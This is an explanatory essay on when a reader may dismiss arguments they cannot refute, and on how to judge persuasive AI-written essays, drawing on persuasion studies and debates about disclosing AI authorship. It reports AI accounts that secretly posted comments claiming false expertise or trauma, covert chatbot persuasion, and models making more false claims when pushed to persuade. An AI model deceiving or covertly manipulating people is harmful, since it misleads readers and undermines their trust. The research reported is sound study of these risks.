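The ancient Greek philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves. To cross a room, you must first get halfway, then cover half the remaining distance, then half of what is left, and so on forever. Nobody can finish an endless series of journeys, he concluded, so nobody can cross the room. Mathematicians can answer that infinitely many distances may add up to a finite one, but people who have never heard this answer still know they can cross a room.

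A reader can reasonably find every step of an argument compelling and still reject the conclusion, because small doubts add up. If an argument has ten independent steps, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, so the chance that it is false may be lower than 40%.

You can be nearly certain that an argument fails while thinking that each of its steps is probably right. Suppose ten steps together guarantee a conclusion that you are 98% sure is false. You must then be at least 98% sure that at least one step is wrong. If you think there is just one mistake and have no idea where it is, each step is still about 90% likely to be right.

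Hardly anyone believes Zeno, so a critic could call his arguments a special case. Fantl therefore concentrates on arguments that convince many people and would still convince them if they had all your evidence. The second requirement excludes cases like that of a murderer who learns that somebody else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The fingerprints might persuade a jury, but the murderer remembers the crime and still knows who did it. The jury would change its mind if it had that memory.

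Disputed claims attract clever people who want to refute them, often with methods that a layperson can't judge. So whenever a layperson knows that a disputed claim is true, somebody could easily produce an argument against it that the layperson would find no flaw in. Fantl calls this the Principle of Modesty. Here modesty is a reason for people to doubt their ability to spot bad arguments, though they usually treat it as a reason to doubt their beliefs.

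The rest of the case is that you learn little from finding such an argument. If you know something even though a seemingly flawless argument against it could easily exist, then finding one shouldn't surprise you much, and you will often still know it. Fantl compares this to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which Sam looks into a magic mirror, sees destruction at home and wants to go back at once. Galadriel reminds him that he already knew such things might be happening when he decided to travel on.

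Fantl accepts that someone who has only just enough evidence to know a claim may lose that knowledge when they meet a good argument against it. His case also assumes that people can know disputed claims. He argues that nothing prevents a layperson from having very strong evidence for one, but says that showing how many such claims people actually know would mean examining them one by one. A reader who thinks that nobody knows the answer to any disputed question could accept his reasoning but would never be able to apply it.

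### Why amateurs may have more right to dismiss

Fantl's most surprising claim is that being an amateur can help you keep knowledge. Surprising evidence should change your mind more than unsurprising evidence. One head tells you very little about whether a coin favours heads, but 1,000 heads in a row tell you a great deal. If you know nothing about statistics, it isn't surprising that a misleading statistical argument looks fine to you, so you have less reason to change your mind than a statistician who is surprised to find no flaw in it.

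Suppose an amateur and an expert each read 1,000 arguments, of which 980 are misleading and 20 are sound. The amateur finds no flaw in half of the misleading arguments and 60% of the sound ones. Of the 502 arguments that seem flawless to the amateur, 490 are misleading, which is about 98%, the same share as among all 1,000. The expert finds no flaw in 2% of the misleading arguments (about 20) and 90% of the sound ones (18). When an argument seems flawless to the expert, the chance that it is misleading therefore falls from 98% to about 52%. Experts seldom fail to find a flaw in an argument here, because most of the arguments are misleading and they find the flaw in most of those.

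Fantl thinks that amateurs should have much less confidence in their reaction to an argument they aren't competent to judge, even if the argument contains evidence. He uses an example from the philosopher David Christensen to answer the objection that this evidence should still count. You solve a logic puzzle, then learn that you have taken a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong. You happen to be immune, and your reasoning was perfect, but you don't know that and should become much less confident in your answer.

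The same reasoning would undermine the amateur's own belief if that belief rested on the same kind of evidence. Fantl's defence works only when you can judge the evidence for your belief but can't judge the evidence against it. By his test, you can judge a kind of evidence if it could give you knowledge by itself. Most people can learn things from expert testimony, but not from an unfamiliar statistical method. So the reader of the pharaoh essay may be able to rely on what Egyptologists say about the dates and discount the study of royal names. But someone who believes that no mammal has 37 legs only because nobody has seen one can't dismiss seeing one, because that belief also rests on what people have seen.

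An argument's existence can also be evidence against your belief if you wouldn't have expected there to be one. Suppose a surgeon tells you that your wrist is fractured. While you wait for a second opinion from your employer's doctor, you notice your X-ray on the desk with a note saying "No visible fracture." You can't read X-rays, but Fantl thinks you no longer know that your wrist is broken, because you wouldn't have expected such an X-ray if it were. The X-ray would be much weaker evidence if you had been certain beforehand that this doctor would produce something to make you doubt the fracture. People should usually expect arguments against disputed claims, since plenty of people are trying to make them.

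Fantl also uses this account to explain why writers should present the other side's case in full. A reader who works through the best objections learns how to judge the evidence, and so can less easily dismiss the argument by saying they know too little to judge it. If the blogger's new version taught the reader how experts test claims about royal names, including the ways such tests go wrong, the reader would have less excuse for ignoring its argument.

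### The dogmatism paradox

Saul Kripke presented a related puzzle in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972. Borges notes that Gilbert Harman discussed a version of it in the 1970s, long before Kripke published his own. It starts from an ordinary piece of knowledge, for example that Tom stole a book:

1. I know that Tom stole the book.
2. Any evidence that he didn't supports something false, so I know that it is misleading.
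3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
4. Therefore I should disregard any future evidence that Tom is innocent.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would let anyone who knows something ignore all future evidence against it. Harman's reply, now standard, is that new evidence can destroy the knowledge. If a reliable witness says that Tom was abroad that day, I may no longer know that Tom stole the book. I would then no longer know that the witness's evidence is misleading, so I would have no right to ignore it.

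Fantl accepts this reply for surprising evidence. For example, most people know that George Washington was the first American president. If enough respected historians announced that this was a hoax, you would stop knowing it and should become less confident. But unlike most philosophers, he thinks evidence you already expected to meet often leaves your knowledge intact.

He also keeps the third step, and has since said outright that he accepts the unwelcome conclusion in some cases. He argues that if you know a decisive reason for doing something, you should do it. For instance, if you know a glass contains petrol, you should normally refuse to drink it. Likewise, if you know an argument is misleading, you should normally refuse to let it lower your confidence.

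Awkwardly, this implies that before the historians speak, you know about Washington and should be unwilling to lower your confidence if they deny it, but once they deny it, you lose the knowledge and should lower your confidence. Someone who heard that the historians were about to appear on television could apparently keep their knowledge by changing the channel.

Another problem, pointed out by Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, is that some evidence is too weak to destroy knowledge. Harman's reply gives no reason to take such evidence into account, so anyone who accepts the third step may apparently ignore it. Suppose you are 99% sure of something and meet ten independent pieces of evidence against it, each 1.5 times as likely if you are wrong as if you are right. Counting them all would lower your confidence to about 63%, but if you ignore each one because you still know you are right, you stay at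 99%. So even a reader who is entitled to dismiss each argument should keep count of the arguments they dismiss.

### The case against closed-mindedness

John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who can't refute the reasons on the other side has no ground for preferring either opinion, and should suspend judgment. By that standard, most people don't know that things move, because they can't refute Zeno's arguments against motion. Fantl rejects Mill's rule in general but accepts a weaker version, that you often need to have refuted some of the best reasons on the other side.

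Kelly's *Following the Argument Where It Leads* (2011) examines Socrates's ideal of following the argument where it leads, which might also seem to rule out Fantl's position. In a summary of the essay in *Online Papers*, Kelly suggests that the ideal involves "modalized reasonableness", which roughly means that you would still be reasonable if things had gone differently. Fantl cites the essay in support of a kind of closed-mindedness toward Zeno. In earlier work that Fantl quotes, Kelly advises people who meet a seemingly flawless argument to ask what best explains their failure to find a flaw. If the best explanation is their own limitations, they should remain unmoved.

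Still, if the reader of the pharaoh essay would have dismissed the new study however good it was, they are too closed-minded to be reasonable in Kelly's sense, even if the textbook dates are correct.

Nathan Ballantyne agrees that people can sometimes dismiss an argument without finding the flaw, but doubts that being an amateur entitles them to. A layperson may find no fault in an article by industry-funded scientists that denies any proven link between smoking and cancer, and still know that smoking causes cancer. Ballantyne thinks this is because the layperson is aware that the experts agree and that the scientists who wrote the article may be biased.

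Ballantyne also imagines an amateur reflecting on their own position. An expert who found the argument flawless would have to become less confident, and the amateur avoids this only because they never did the work. The amateur then wonders why laziness should protect a belief. When an amateur rejects an argument because its conclusion seems obviously false, Ballantyne replies that people can't rely on their sense of what is obvious in a field where they have seen little of the evidence.

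Fantl has answered that the amateur can instead reason that the argument was bound to look impressive to somebody who doesn't understand it, and that an expert could presumably find the mistake. If the amateur learns that an expert tried and failed to find it, they may lose their knowledge too. Fantl adds that it is sometimes enough that a belief seems obvious, since nobody needs training in ethics to know that certain acts are terribly wrong. Laypeople also have other support for their beliefs, so someone who isn't a botanist can still know that chlorophyll makes plants green.

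Fantl and Ballantyne would probably agree about a reader who has strong testimony from Egyptologists and an argument they can't judge. They would disagree about someone with only a feeling to go on. Fantl thinks a person can know from such a feeling that there are no psychic powers, and keep that knowledge despite statistical studies they can't fault. Ballantyne's doubts seem stronger here, especially for readers of essays on unfamiliar subjects. The dates of a dynasty don't feel obvious to anyone who hasn't studied Egypt, and if they did, the feeling wouldn't be evidence that the dates were right.

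The most serious objection is that people with false beliefs can use the same reasoning, and members of echo chambers already do. Someone may feel sure they know that humans are not warming the planet, conclude that every climate scientist's argument is misleading, and stop listening.

Fantl replies that his principle is about what people should do if they know something, and that people who wrongly think they know it are misapplying the principle. Similarly, you shouldn't shoot if the gun is loaded, even though people are sometimes wrong about whether it is. He also thinks people can often tell what they know from what they merely believe. For example, he thinks he knows that sexual orientation is morally neutral, but not that a particular rise in the minimum wage won't increase unemployment.

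That defence of the principle is fair, but it doesn't help someone who is wrong and feels certain. Sensible people check whether a gun is loaded even when they feel sure it's empty, because checking is easy and a mistake could kill someone. Anyone who plans to ignore arguments needs a similar check on whether they know as much as they think.

### Whether to argue at all

If a friend sends you an essay whose argument you know is misleading, Fantl thinks you shouldn't discuss it open-mindedly. But he warns that if you discuss it closed-mindedly, you must either admit that nothing will change your mind, which tends to put people off, or hide this, which deceives them. He thinks it's sometimes better not to discuss the argument at all, with exceptions such as correcting simple errors or standing up for people it demeans.

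Fantl criticizes the Listening Project, which works on community disputes by asking people gentle, non-judgmental questions. Its founder, Herb Walters, talked this way with a man named Jeff who held racist beliefs. Fantl objects that Walters couldn't show that he disagreed or fully explain why he was asking. The door-to-door canvassers in Marshall's example faced the same criticism.

McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more hopeful. She imagines a good friend who loses their job, spends months at home on social media and starts to believe parts of QAnon, a conspiracy theory. She would try to understand what drew the friend in and help them feel secure enough to reconsider, rather than start with a long list of facts. She compares this to helping someone with an irrational fear, where evidence alone rarely works and keeping some of your opinions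 to yourself isn't deceptive.

McCormick borrows a test from the philosopher Rae Langton for whether you have merely used someone. If you bake a cake with a friend because you need their skill, and they know this and enjoy baking, you haven't merely used them. But if you secretly want the cake to seduce their boyfriend, you have merely used them, because they can't agree to a goal they don't know about. McCormick thinks the friend who believes in QAnon might share the goal of regaining control over their own thinking.

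Fantl has replied that he and McCormick mostly disagree about how difficult it is to change a friend's mind without deceiving them. He accepts that some people can do it, but thinks it takes unusual charm. He also thinks that leaving something out is deceptive if the other person would have acted differently had they known. You needn't tell someone why you want directions to a restaurant, but an estate agent who hides the fact that a house's sellers are avowed Nazis is withholding something that might stop the sale. Likewise, the friend might not want to talk to somebody who has no intention of learning from them.

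It seems fairest to tell the friend where you stand and offer to talk anyway, even if this makes you less persuasive. This doesn't apply when you read an essay alone, since you can't deceive an author who doesn't know you are there. You can read the pharaoh essay without being willing to change your mind and still learn something about temples, just as people study Zeno's paradoxes to learn about infinity.

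### Telling justified dismissal from stubbornness

The arguments on both sides suggest four conditions for dismissing an argument you can't refute:

1. You have strong support for your belief, of a kind that you can judge.
2. The argument relies on evidence or methods that you can't judge, so it could easily have convinced you even if it were wrong.
3. You already had good reason to expect misleading arguments of this kind.
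4. You can say what would change your mind, and as far as you know it hasn't happened.

The last condition, being able to say what would change your mind, guards against false certainty. For the reader of the pharaoh essay, it might be several Egyptologists accepting the overlap after examining the inscription. Someone who can't think of anything that would change their mind is probably protecting the belief, unless the claim is as basic as the existence of motion.

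Someone who believes that the Holocaust happened may read a technical argument that the walls of the gas chambers contain too little cyanide residue, and not know enough chemistry to refute it. But survivors, perpetrators and Nazi documents all describe the killings, and historians in many countries agree that they took place. A layperson can see how strong that evidence is. Deniers have been producing arguments for decades, so another one is no surprise. The reader can also say what would shake their belief, such as historians in many countries finding that the main documents were forgeries. They can reasonably dismiss the argument and let chemists examine the details.

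Nineteenth-century doctors had much less excuse. The Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis worked at a Vienna maternity hospital that had two clinics. In 1846 about 11% of mothers died in the clinic that trained doctors, compared with about 3% in the one that trained midwives. The doctors and their students often came to the ward straight from dissecting corpses. In 1847 Semmelweis made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the next year the death rate in their clinic was about 1%. For years afterwards, many leading obstetricians still blamed the deaths on bad air and other causes.

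The doctors' belief in bad air lacked strong support, because it poorly explained why two clinics in the same hospital had different death rates. They were able to judge the argument, which depended on counting deaths in their own field. They had no reason to expect such a large fall in deaths if handwashing didn't matter. They also had a motive to resist, since accepting the argument meant accepting that they had killed their patients. Semmelweis couldn't explain exactly how matter from corpses caused the disease, and he didn't publish a full account until 1861. Those were reasons to want more evidence, which any doubtful doctor could have collected by washing their hands and counting the deaths.

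## Judging persuasive text written by AI

Suppose the blogger admits that an AI model wrote most of the longer pharaoh essay. The blogger typed in the theory about two overlapping dynasties, asked for the most convincing case possible, and changed a few sentences. The reader was already struggling to judge the study of royal names. Now they also have to ask whether an AI is more persuasive than a human writer, and whose word they are taking for the claims they can't check.

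Most research on AI persuasion is about conversations. Its findings may not apply to essays, because an essay's writer can't respond to a reader's doubts as they arise or switch arguments when one fails to persuade.

### What makes an AI persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political opinion, discussed it with an AI instructed to push them towards a particular stance, and rated it again. They could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, which took about nine minutes. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points out of 100, compared with people who had no such conversation.

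The researchers gave the AI one of eight persuasion strategies at random. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from psychology did worse than that basic instruction, including "deep canvassing", the non-judgmental method used by the door-to-door canvassers in Marshall's example.

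Further training also helped. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second AI to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made models that anyone can download 2.3 points more persuasive. One small model rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference.

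In these experiments, giving the AI information about the participant, such as their politics and the reasons for their opinion, made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and never more than one point. An essay that is the same for everybody can therefore be nearly as persuasive as one tailored to each reader.

The most persuasive methods mostly got the AI to make more checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion, but the claims became less accurate. Across all the experiments, fact-checking software rated 81% of claims accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the AI was instructed to argue using facts and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. It made about 22 claims per conversation,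 and 30% of them were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have done the persuading. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it was slightly less persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, though the difference could be chance. After accounting for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that more false claims meant more persuasion. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product, perhaps because an AI that has to produce a lot of facts starts to run out of true ones.

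The test of made-up information wasn't very strong, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Costello and colleagues found that an AI promoting conspiracy theories was much less persuasive when it had to be accurate, so false claims probably matter more when few true ones support the conclusion.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

If facts are what persuade people, an AI should have an advantage, because it can recall and type them much faster than a person can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The participants didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI, and in most conversations the partner argued for one of ten British policies.

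The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research, and earned more the better they did relative to the AI. The most persuasive could also win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

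| Persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also open any of their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

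In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's lead seems to come largely from its speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and participants thought that its arguments were weaker and that they had learned less.

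Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. But a 54% increase took the debaters from about three claims per conversation to between four and five, so the slowed-down AI was making more than twice as many claims as they were and was only as persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have persuaded people partly by other means.

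Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. So a reader who feels well informed about Egypt after reading the pharaoh essay can't take that feeling as a sign that the information was right.

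Most of the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about the charity no longer gave detectably more to it.

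### From conversations to essays

In the 2025 experiments, some participants read a 200-word message by an AI instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with a later model, GPT-4.5. The message alone still moved opinions by about 7 points, which is a lot for something people can read in a minute.

Part of the gap may exist because a conversation can include more claims. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment that presented the same facts and claims in different styles. In one, the AI asked reflective questions to help people persuade themselves. The styles moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, so asking questions gave the AI no great advantage when it had no extra facts.

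This makes a difference to how worried the reader should be that an AI wrote the pharaoh essay. In a typical conversation in the debater experiments, the AI wrote about 1,900 words, the length of a short essay. The coached debaters wrote fewer than 300. An essayist doesn't have to answer anybody within two minutes, and could spend months filling 1,900 words with facts. So the AI's advantage over a skilled human is probably much smaller in an essay than in a conversation. (This is an inference from why the AI won. Neither set of experiments compared long essays by people with long essays by AI.)

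AI clearly makes persuasive essays easier to write. In dkl9's view, a convincing case used to be some evidence for a claim because such cases were hard to make. Suppose that a hobbyist working alone can produce a convincing essay 30% of the time for a true theory about the pharaohs and 10% of the time for a false one. Such an essay then has a likelihood ratio of 3:1 and raises a 5% prior to about 14%. Now suppose that with an AI's help the same hobbyist succeeds 90% of the time with a true theory and 80% of the time with a false one. The ratio drops to 1.125:1, and the essay raises the 5% prior to only about 5.6%.

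Readers should therefore be less impressed by a convincing essay than they would have been a few years ago, even if its author denies using AI, because they usually can't be sure the denial is true. Fantl's Principle of Modesty has also become easier to accept, since anyone with a theory can now use an AI model to try to produce an argument in which a layperson will find no flaw.

An essay with a lot of facts also takes much longer to check than to generate. If the pharaoh essay makes 60 claims and each takes five minutes to look up, checking them all would take five hours. But most facts in an essay like this don't support the conclusion. The reader can skip the height of the temple and the names of the quarries, and check the claims about the inscription and the scribes.

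### Persuasion outside the experiments

AI may do so well in persuasion experiments because participants agree to pay attention. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

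Joshua Kalla, who also tested the door-to-door canvassers, then tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of those had one openly persuasive conversation afterwards.

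Eight weeks of secret persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The secret persuasion may have had little effect because economic policy seldom comes up when people use a chatbot for something else, or because passing remarks don't persuade. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anybody to sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

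Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects in the real world and finds hardly any. Some campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. In one campaign, 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept going for an hour or more, which is only 170 to 340 of every 100,000 people contacted. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly. They also did worse than the polls had predicted, whereas a late swing produced by their advertisements would have made them do better. Tadepalli adds that OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five operations, none of which had reached a real audience. Many such operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody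 else was replying.

The text-message figures are good evidence that getting attention is hard. The election result is much weaker evidence, because parties lose for many reasons and nobody knows how they would have done without the advertisements. Tadepalli also asks whether anyone has changed their mind because of an obvious bot on social media. Probably few people have, but successful bots wouldn't be obvious. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which 34 AI accounts secretly posted more than 1,500 comments in an online community over four months. The accounts guessed people's age, ethnicity and politics from their old posts, and claimed professional expertise or personal trauma. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment was over.

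Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees with Tadepalli that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Generating the AI's text costs almost nothing, so most of that money must go on reaching people.

This should reassure someone worried about elections more than it reassures the reader of the pharaoh essay. That reader chose the essay and read it to the end, so the blogger has already overcome the obstacle that stops most AI persuasion. The reader is more like Kalla's participants in the open conversation than those whose chatbot slipped in an occasional remark, except that the reader couldn't reply.

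### Whose word the reader is taking

An AI essay that persuades no better than a human one might still deserve less trust, because of who stands behind it. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT (2025) argues that nobody stands behind text written by a large language model (LLM). TsviBT says that readers mostly want contact with the mind that produced a text. If two people who think in quite different ways published identical texts, the difference in their thinking would therefore still matter, even though readers see only the words. On this view, publishing AI text as though a person wrote it gives readers nothing to make contact with.

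Someone who asserts a claim stakes some reputation on it. Other people can remember whether it turned out to be true, ask what the person meant, and find out where they got it. In TsviBT's example, David thinks Alice should be ostracized because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their accusations from Eve, David needs to know that he has only one accuser. He can find out by asking them, but he couldn't question an AI-written accusation in the same way. Ten bloggers might publish ten essays for the new chronology after consulting the same AI model. Their agreement would be hardly stronger evidence than the agreement of the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

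TsviBT would rather people published their prompts (the instructions they gave the AI) than the AI's text, and argues that there is little reason to post text with nothing surprising in it. If something in it is surprising, either you haven't investigated it and don't know it well enough to post it, or you have and could write something better yourself. The last claim is the weakest, since many people understand a subject well but write badly or have to write in a foreign language.

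The case for seeing the prompt is stronger than TsviBT makes it. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to argue with facts. If a conclusion depends on three independent claims, the chance that all three are accurate is 0.78^3, or about 47%, without that instruction and 0.62^3, or about 24%, with it. So a reader who knows only which AI wrote an essay doesn't know how reliable the essay is. The blogger could have typed "Summarize the evidence on when these dynasties ruled" or "Make the most convincing case that they overlapped," and the essay may not show which.

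Some of TsviBT's readers thought the argument went too far. One imagined two posts. The first is a 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous mathematical conjecture, and anybody can easily verify that it does. The second is a collection of first-person stories about human rights abuses, gathered from Vietnam War veterans. If an AI turned out to have produced both posts, the number would be just as valuable, but the stories would be worthless. Most writing falls in between. The same commenter gave the example of a post that its author had drafted and then reworked with AI. It included a remark about the author's teenage years online. The remark was honest, since it was in the original draft word for word, but the commenter found it hard to say whether the whole post counted as AI-generated.

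Others objected to the claim that no mind is investigating anything behind AI text, pointing out that AI models already looked things up, ran code and corrected themselves. TsviBT answered that this wasn't the kind of investigation that produces interesting new concepts. That reply looks weaker now that AI does a growing share of scientific research, but the main argument doesn't depend on it. TsviBT added that even if AI models have minds, their text still isn't the testimony of the person who posts it. Another commenter said that passing off a ghostwriter's words as your own raises most of the same problems, but that this rarely mattered before because ghostwriters are expensive.

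The philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call what an AI produces "quasi-testimony". People can learn from it, although no person with moral standing vouches for it. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a speaker must be open to sanctions from the people it deals with to assert something, and that current language models aren't. But they also consider proxy assertions, which an AI produces on a person's behalf. If the blogger publishes the pharaoh essay under their own name, they assert its claims, much as a manager who signs a letter is responsible for it even if an assistant wrote it.

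On this view the reader has the blogger's word, but it is only as reliable as the blogger's checking. A blogger who can't read hieroglyphs can't vouch for the AI's translation of the inscription, only for having looked it up in a published catalogue, if they did.

The reader can still rely on AI text without trusting it, as Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his walks. This is reasonable where someone has measured how often the model is right on similar questions under similar instructions, but it makes little sense for an essay that the model was told to make persuasive.

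The reader can check different claims in the pharaoh essay in different ways. The inference from the overlap to the later dates is as good or bad as it would be from a human. The claim about what the inscription says needs a source, whoever wrote it. For the study of royal names, the reader needs to see the data, because an AI can describe a count that nobody made. If the essay has an exciting passage about discovering the inscription by torchlight, the reader should ask the blogger whether it happened.

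### Rules for publishing AI text

Several writers and websites have tried to make it clearer whose claims a reader is seeing. The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about AI, said in March 2026 that he himself writes anything on his blog that expresses an opinion or uses "I". He lets an AI update software documentation, but he removes sentences such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because the AI has made up the reason.

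LessWrong used to let established users include AI-assisted text if they vouched for all of it. The guideline was to spend at least one minute on every 50 words and to leave out anything the author hadn't verified or didn't understand. For a 5,000-word essay, the minimum is 100 minutes, enough to read it closely several times but not to check many sources.

The site tightened its rules in March 2026. Authors must now put AI output inside marked blocks, and the site's automatic checks on experienced users' posts now more closely resemble those on newcomers' posts. One critic called this a blanket ban on substantial AI help. Another user was puzzled by that, since the blocks allow AI text as long as readers can see what it is. A stronger objection came from a commenter who had written several popular posts with a lot of AI help and varying amounts of editing. The rule treats such posts the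 same as text that someone pasted in without reading, and the commenter thought readers would take the marking as a sign to ignore them.

Blocks that mark AI-written text are useful when an essay mixes human and AI writing, because they show which sentences the author didn't write. But readers mainly want to know which claims somebody has checked, and a carefully verified paragraph inside a block may be more reliable than a careless one outside it. An author could address this by adding a sentence about what they verified and how.

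### Detectors, labels and warnings

Rules like these depend on authors being honest about their use of AI, or on someone catching those who aren't. The Effective Altruism Forum first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some people who hadn't used it to write disclosed it anyway, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had edited it substantially. In July 2026 the forum began to label posts automatically using Pangram, a detection program its moderators had found "remarkably accurate". The moderators were well placed to notice when human writing was wrongly labeled as AI, but they would have had more trouble noticing AI text that both they and the program missed.

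Readers can still learn something from a missing label if a good detector does the labeling. Suppose that 40 of every 100 essays are AI-written and half of those are labeled as such by their authors. Of the 80 essays without a label, 20, or 25%, are AI-written. Now suppose that a detector labels the essays instead, catching 90% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the others. About 63 essays then have no label, and only 4 of them, or 6%, are AI-written.

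In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models could recognize persuasion, rather than AI authorship, in texts written by people and by AI. They had AI models generate about 65,000 short texts in six languages by paraphrasing human texts, making their persuasion stronger or subtler, or writing something persuasive from a one-sentence summary.

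In English, the detectors scored AI text written from a summary about 10% higher than human text, probably because an AI asked to persuade tends to overdo it. But the scores were about 20% lower when the AI was told to persuade subtly. So a reader who asks an AI model whether the pharaoh essay is trying to persuade them will learn more from a yes than from a no. However, the texts averaged fewer than 100 words, and a long essay gives a detector more evidence.

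People might notice some signs of AI themselves. In the debater experiments, participants rated the AI 7.5 points more human-like when it wrote short messages slowly. But an essay doesn't show how quickly it was written, and readers expect essays to be long.

Telling readers that an AI wrote something doesn't seem to make it less persuasive, and may even make it more so. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research hasn't found that such labels reduce persuasion. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments on one-off messages, which are more like essays than conversations are. People who believed that a message came from an AI were more open to an opposing view, more willing to share the message and look for more information about that side, and less hostile towards the people who held that view.

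More openness to a message is good if the message is accurate and harmful if it isn't. Labeling text as AI-written is useful even if it doesn't change how persuasive the text is, because readers then know that "I" in the text may not refer to anyone.

Warnings may work better than labels. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning gave some protection to participants who saw it before a conversation in which an AI tried to change their views. That's more encouraging than the research on repeated statements, where a general warning made no detectable difference, but the result may not carry over from conversations to essays.

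People may be more open to AI partly because they argue with it less. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants debated questions such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but an AI wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's stated view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

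Their explanation was that an AI can't be persuaded. Many thought it had no real opinions, or its makers had fixed them in advance, so there was no point in answering. But arguing back also protects your own beliefs, because you have to think of objections. A reader of an essay has no one there to persuade either, whoever wrote it, and may be even less inclined to object if they know an AI wrote it. One remedy is to write the objections as a letter to the blogger, who chose to publish the essay and could still take it down.
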